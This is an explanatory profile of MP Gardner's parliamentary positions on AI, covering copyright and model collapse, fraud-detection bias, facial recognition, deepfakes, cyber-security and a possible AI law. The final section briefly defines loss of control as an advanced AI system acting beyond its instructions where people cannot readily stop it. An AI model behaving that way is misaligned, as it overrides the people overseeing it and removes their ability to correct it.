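Gardner made her maiden speech on 2 September 2024, in a debate on technology in public services. It was the first day back after the summer break, during which riots had broken out in several English towns and cities. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2024) records that the deputy prime minister told MPs earlier that afternoon about meeting people in Stoke-on-Trent and other places hit by the violence.

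New MPs usually talk about their constituency and its past members, and Gardner used two local figures to introduce her argument about technology. One was Jack Ashley, the seat's Labour MP from 1966 to 1992, who became deaf after an operation early in his time in Parliament and campaigned for disabled people for decades. She spoke of him in connection with assistive technology. In the 1970s Ashley followed Commons debates using one of the first live captioning systems. An operator typed MPs' words on a shorthand machine, and a computer turned the shorthand into text on a screen in front of him.

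Ashley's captions are a good example of technology in public life, partly because the person who depended on them could tell when they were wrong. When a sentence was obviously garbled, he could ask a colleague what somebody had said. The visa applicants whom the Home Office sorted by software had no similar way to check the results.

The other figure was the eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood, whom Gardner cited to argue that good technology needs people from many disciplines. Wedgwood ran thousands of experiments on clays and glazes, invented a device for measuring the heat of a kiln, hired artists to design his pots and sold them through a London showroom. The company he founded has its factory in Barlaston, which the boundary changes had just brought into her seat.

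This widened her earlier argument for bringing more women into AI teams. The broader argument is easier to defend in one respect, because a radiologist knows things about scans that a programmer does not, whatever their sex or background.

She was hopeful about AI in radiology, where software can mark suspicious areas on a scan or move urgent cases up the queue. Later evidence has supported her. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025, Hernström and colleagues compared ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, with screening supported by AI. The software gave each scan a risk score, and one radiologist read the low-scoring scans while two read the high-scoring ones. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, with 44% less reading work and hardly any more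 false alarms. Some of the extra cancers may have been harmless.

Gardner had warned about biased models in welfare and fraud detection. Three months after her speech, The Guardian reported on the Department for Work and Pensions' internal assessment of a model that checked claims for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The assessment found that the model wrongly picked out people from some groups more often than others. The department replied that a member of staff always made the final decision.

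Human oversight was also one of Gardner's main demands, but having a person check the claims a model flags is not enough. Suppose two grols each contain 1,000 claimants, 20 of whom are committing fraud. The model sends an investigator 100 people from the first group and 50 from the second, with 15 fraudsters in each batch. The investigator then judges every case correctly. No innocent claimant permanently loses money, but 85 in the first group have been investigated and perhaps paid late, compared with 35 in the second. The investigator sees only the cases the model selects, so cannot notice the difference. Somebody also has to check the model's selections group by group and send some claims for review at random.

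The Swedish trial had stronger oversight because a radiologist read every scan, including those the software rated low-risk. This is feasible in breast screening, where a doctor can read a scan quickly, and worthwhile because a missed cancer can be fatal. A department with millions of claims could not investigate them all, and most claimants would not want it to.

Gardner summed up her approach as "safety first". This is sound advice for the fraud model, since the department can go back to its older checks while it repairs the software, and the delay mostly costs money. In radiology, delay can also harm patients. If a tool does find dangerous cancers earlier, some patients are diagnosed later for each year of extra testing. Someone who applied the slogan strictly would consider only the harm the software might do and overlook these later diagnoses.

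## What she has argued about AI in Parliament

### Committee and all-party group

On 21 October 2024, seven weeks after her first speech, Gardner joined the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Like other select committees, it is a cross-party group of MPs that examines a government department's work, takes evidence and publishes reports. It also had to check that policy across government rested on sound scientific evidence, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee*. Select committees can question ministers and companies in public. The government normally answers their reports within two months, but ministers can reject the recommendations.

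She left the committee on 11 November 2026, according to Parliament's membership record, which gives no reason. By then the committee had lost its formal responsibility for AI policy. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the science department, dividing its work between the Cabinet Office and two other departments, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that the committee would become the Science and Technology Committee and officially cover only the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers.

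Gardner's other post is co-chair of the all-party parliamentary group (APPG) on AI. An APPG is an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers with a shared interest and no formal powers. She was co-chair in January 2025, and APPG AI (2026) still listed her in June 2026, alongside Tim Clement-Jones, the peer who had spoken at the WLinAI launch. She probably still holds the post.

The group mostly holds evidence sessions. The speakers at APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) included a Cambridge professor of machine learning, a software company's chief AI officer and a technology lawyer. The group cannot compel anyone to attend or require a minister to reply, so its influence depends on its members using what they learn from it in their other work in Parliament.

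### Copyright and the opt-out

A company that copies protected works in the UK to train a commercial AI model generally needs the owners' permission. In December 2024 the government proposed a text and data mining exception, which would let AI developers copy such works without a licence unless the owners opted out by marking their work in a form that software can read.

Gardner opposed this on 27 January 2025, in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025), and again on 7 May, when she warned MPs of a "reductive spiral into mediocrity". Most critics of the exception said it was unfair to artists. Gardner agreed, but also argued that it would damage the AI industry:

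1. The quality of training data matters more than the quantity.
2. Good human-made data is finite, and developers could use up the public stock of human text between 2026 and 2032.
3. If developers can copy creative work for free, artists will lose control of it, and some will move abroad or give up.
4. Developers will then have to train on the output of AI models, which leads to model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones.

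Her evidence that data quality matters most came from her PhD. She told MPs she had chosen a small, high-quality dataset over a large one and that her model "worked better than expected". But she never built the larger dataset, so her thesis cannot show which would have worked better. Her model was also built for one narrow question about proteins, while a language model has to cover almost any subject.

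Gunasekar and colleagues provided better evidence in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023). They trained phi-1, a small Microsoft coding model, on about 7 billion tokens (words or parts of words), chosen or written to resemble a good textbook. It solved 50.6% of a standard set of programming problems, more than many larger models trained on far more data. But another AI model had written about a billion of those tokens. The result supports Gardner's point about data quality but counts against her description of AI output as "fool's gold".

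The dates come from Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, who estimated when developers would be training on roughly the whole stock of public human text. Gardner told MPs that "we could run out next year", the earliest date in the range. Developers can reuse old text and train on images, video and private data. The shortage has not stopped progress. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) described the most capable models as advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks.

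Gardner compared Britain's creative work to a gold reserve that no sensible country would give away. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a novelist still has her book after an AI developer copies it. But she may lose sales if the developer's model can write passable novels. Gardner did not estimate how many artists would stop working, and her argument about the AI industry depends on that number being large.

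### What the experiments on model collapse found

The best-known experiment appears in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare material tends to disappear first, because a sample of text often misses it and the next model is then not trained on it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a passage about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

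In another version they kept 10% of the original human text in every round, and quality fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the same idea more fully in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They either replaced the old data in each round or added the new AI output to it. Language models trained on short children's stories got worse when the researchers replaced the data, but not when they let it accumulate. The researchers also proved a result for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight-line relationship to data. If $c$ is the error of the first model, trained only on real data, the error of the $n$th model is:

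$$E_n = cn \quad \text{(replacing)}, \qquad E_n \le c\left(1+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65c \quad \text{(accumulating)}$$

The tenth model therefore has ten times the original error if each dataset replaces the last, but at most about 1.55 times if the data accumulate. Each new batch still adds mistakes, but it makes up a shrinking share of the total.

Synthetic data can cause problems even when the human data is kept. Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that, in a simplified setting, a model can stop improving as its dataset grows even if only 1% of the data is synthetic.

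These results make Gardner's prediction unlikely in the form she gave it. Changing copyright law would not delete the human text that developers already hold, and they have good reason to keep using it. A slower decline is more plausible, because if fewer people write and paint for a living, models will have less new human work to learn from and may become dated or repetitive. Unlicensed copying does not cause collapse by itself, and in the short run it gives developers more human data. Her case for licensing is stronger when it rests on artists' pay and control over their work.

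### The developers' case and the law now

AI developers argue that a model learns statistical patterns from works and does not resell copies of them. They also object to the cost of licensing, because a start-up cannot negotiate with millions of authors and photographers, while Google or Microsoft can pay for large collections. A licensing rule could therefore strengthen the large foreign companies that Gardner wants Britain to rely on less. Collective licensing would reduce this problem, since one body could sell permission for many works at once, as happens with music played in shops.

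Developers can also train abroad. EU law already has a copyright exception that lets rights holders opt out, and American companies rely on the doctrine of fair use. Gardner proposed applying British copyright rules to every generative model marketed in the UK. This would probably need new legislation. In November 2025 the High Court ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image model trained abroad was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. Getty sought to appeal the ruling.

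She also wanted developers to disclose what data they had used, in a form that artists and regulators could understand. Without that, an illustrator has little chance of proving that a company copied her drawings. Gardner suggested a possible exemption for academic research. British law already allows copying for non-commercial research, which includes much academic work.

Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025 without either the opt-out exception or the disclosure rules that many peers had wanted. The act required the government to report on copyright and AI within nine months. In that report, in March 2026, ministers said they no longer preferred the opt-out and left the law unchanged. Gardner had won on the exception for now, but not on disclosure or the extension to models trained abroad. Musicians, publishers and the House of Lords had also campaigned against the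 exception, and it is impossible to say how much her speeches contributed.

In July 2026 she supported a more modest measure, the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill, which she called a "light-touch approach". It would require operators of bots that systematically copy British websites to identify themselves and state their purpose. A newspaper could then allow a search engine's bot and block one that collects training data. But a dishonest operator can disguise a bot as an ordinary reader, so the law would need investigators as well as a register.

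### Deepfakes and facial recognition

On 17 July 2025, when MPs discussed her committee's report on social media and misinformation, Gardner asked about plans to improve the labelling of AI-generated content. She wanted new oversight with "clear, enforceable standards and penalties".

A label can be a visible notice or information hidden in the file. Both work best with companies that intend to comply. A fraudster who fakes a chief executive's voice will not label the recording, and a screenshot can remove hidden information from a picture. Labels might even help fraudsters if people assume that anything unlabelled is real. Penalties would still be useful against large platforms, because they can preserve labels when users upload files and a regulator can identify and fine them.

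A year later, on 8 July 2026, she raised deepfakes with the science secretary at a committee hearing and said that "people should have rights to their own voice and their own image". British law has no general right to either. A celebrity can sue over a false endorsement, and other laws cover fraud, private information and sexual images. But a little-known actor whose voice a company clones may struggle to find a law that applies.

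A new right would fill that gap but could also cover satire, news reports and human impressionists, so it would need exceptions. Parliament would also have to decide whether people could sell it. If they could, a studio might make a young actor sign away her voice for life to get her first job. She would be better protected if nobody could permanently give up the right to refuse. Gardner's statement leaves these choices open.

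She has also questioned the use of AI to recognise real faces. On 23 March 2026, according to Westminster Brief's archive of her contributions, she told the Home Office that police efficiency mattered but that there had been wrongful arrests linked to live facial recognition. Even when a system is very accurate, many of its matches can be false. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 people, ten of whom the police want. The software recognises nine of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest, which is five people, so more than a third of its 14 alerts are wrong. The police can reply that they have found nine suspects and that an officer checks each match before making an arrest, although the check helps only if the officer is willing to overrule the software.

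In a December 2025 debate on digital ID, Gardner told MPs that she had audited algorithms and processes behind identification systems, and that she chaired the all-party parliamentary group on digital identity.

### The sovereign AI fund and the meaning of "AI"

In a debate on 10 March 2026, Gardner welcomed the government's £500 million sovereign AI fund, which is meant to build up British AI, but asked how it would differ from earlier schemes. Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty Debate* records her asking who would receive support, what value judgments would guide the choices, and who would check that recipients used the money as intended. She wanted the checks to continue after a funded product was finished. She also warned against being "dazzled by big promises with big tech", especially from non-British companies.

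Many of the investments made by a fund for new companies are likely to fail, and officials who must show measurable results may choose safe projects that would have found private money anyway. Long reporting duties are also harder for a firm of six people than for a multinational, and Gardner wants small firms to benefit. The government could deal with much of this by publishing every award and the reasons for it, then judging the fund on all its investments together.

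She also complained that people use "technology", "digital" and "AI" as if they meant the same thing. If ordinary software such as a council's online parking form counts as AI, a minister can announce spending on it as a large investment in AI. She had made a similar point a month earlier, when she asked a witness on cyber-security whether by "AI" he meant something other than straightforward machine learning.

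Definitions go out of date, and Ian Levy of Amazon, another witness at those hearings, advised against putting definitions of specific technologies in the bill itself. His objection applies less to a fund, because officials can revise its rules every year without asking Parliament to change the law.

### Cyber-security and regulators

The hearings were part of the committee stage of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, when MPs examine a bill in detail. The bill covers companies that essential services depend on, such as data centres and firms that run other organisations' computer systems. Gardner told witnesses in February 2026 that she had worked with several regulators, including the Information Commissioner's Office, and knew the "joys and frustrations" of getting them to work together.

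Companies regulated by more than one body may have to report the same attack several times. According to Parallel Parliament, Jill Broom of the technology trade body techUK said its members wanted a single reporting platform. Gardner doubted that one could be built quickly. A shared platform would spare companies some paperwork, but each regulator would still have to decide what to do with the report. Sanjana Mehta, another witness, warned that unclear thresholds might lead companies to report too much.

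Gardner pressed harder on company boards, asking Broom twice whether the law should require businesses to have a board member responsible for cyber-security. The government's annual survey found that 27% had one in 2025, down from 38% in 2021. Broom said there was an argument for a requirement, but some organisations could bear a disproportionate burden and techUK needed to test the idea with its members. At the next sitting, Gardner herself raised the difficulty for smaller companies.

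There is a precedent in banking, where British regulators can hold a senior manager personally responsible for a particular part of a bank's work. In 2023 they fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a failed computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. A named director has a personal reason to ask for money and staff before an attack. But a small company might give the title to whoever is least able to refuse it, so it would make more sense to apply the duty only to large firms and essential services.

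Gardner also asked whether essential services needed more failsafes, including non-technical ones. A hospital with paper copies of its drug charts, for example, can keep treating patients while its computers are down.

On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said cyber-security had to be a matter for every boardroom. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he did not propose the legal duty Gardner had asked about.

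### An AI law and loss of control

Gardner rejects the idea that regulation holds back innovation. "It simply does not," she told MPs in her copyright speech. She argued in a PoliticsHome article on 17 November 2025 that ethical frameworks and good governance build the public trust that lasting growth needs. The article, *Harnessing AI for a greener future*, is about using AI in energy grids and advanced manufacturing.

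Her claim is too broad. Janssen and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the EU's data protection law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Some rules clearly reduce innovation, but others help it, as when a hospital buys a new scanner because a regulator has already checked that it is safe. The effect depends on the cost of complying and on whether buyers could have judged the product themselves.

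The government objects to a general AI law because the risks differ from one use to another. In January 2026 Lord Leong told peers that existing regulators could apply shared principles such as safety and fairness to their own sectors, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June the government again told the Lords that most AI needed regulation at the point of use. It had also asked 19 regulators for plans to enable safe innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Regulation at the point of use suits a diagnostic tool, which the medicines regulator understands well, but is less suited to a general-purpose model, because thousands of companies may build products on it and none of them can correct a fault in the model itself.

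On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is not Gardner's committee, called for an AI bill. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. In the full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee objected that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It also wanted people to know when AI affects decisions about them, much as WLinAI had in 2019.

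The government had two months to respond and does not appear to have published a formal reply by early December, but its position is fairly clear. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. In October, the AI minister had called for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

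Much of that argument concerns loss of control, in which an advanced AI system acts beyond its instructions and people cannot readily stop it. Gardner has made no known statement on the subject. MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), but the debate is not among her listed contributions. Her question about failsafes comes closest, though it was about cyber-attacks and breakdowns. She may have discussed loss of control in the APPG or at a committee hearing.

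Other MPs have taken the lead on AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a session on 13 October at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they had left over safety concerns. The committee, of which Gardner is not a member, published a report on AI safety in November. She may still have to take a position, because Narayan said in October that the government was considering how to strengthen the cyber-security bill against loss of control. The bill was then in the Lords, and if peers add such measures, it will return to the Commons for MPs to accept or reject them.
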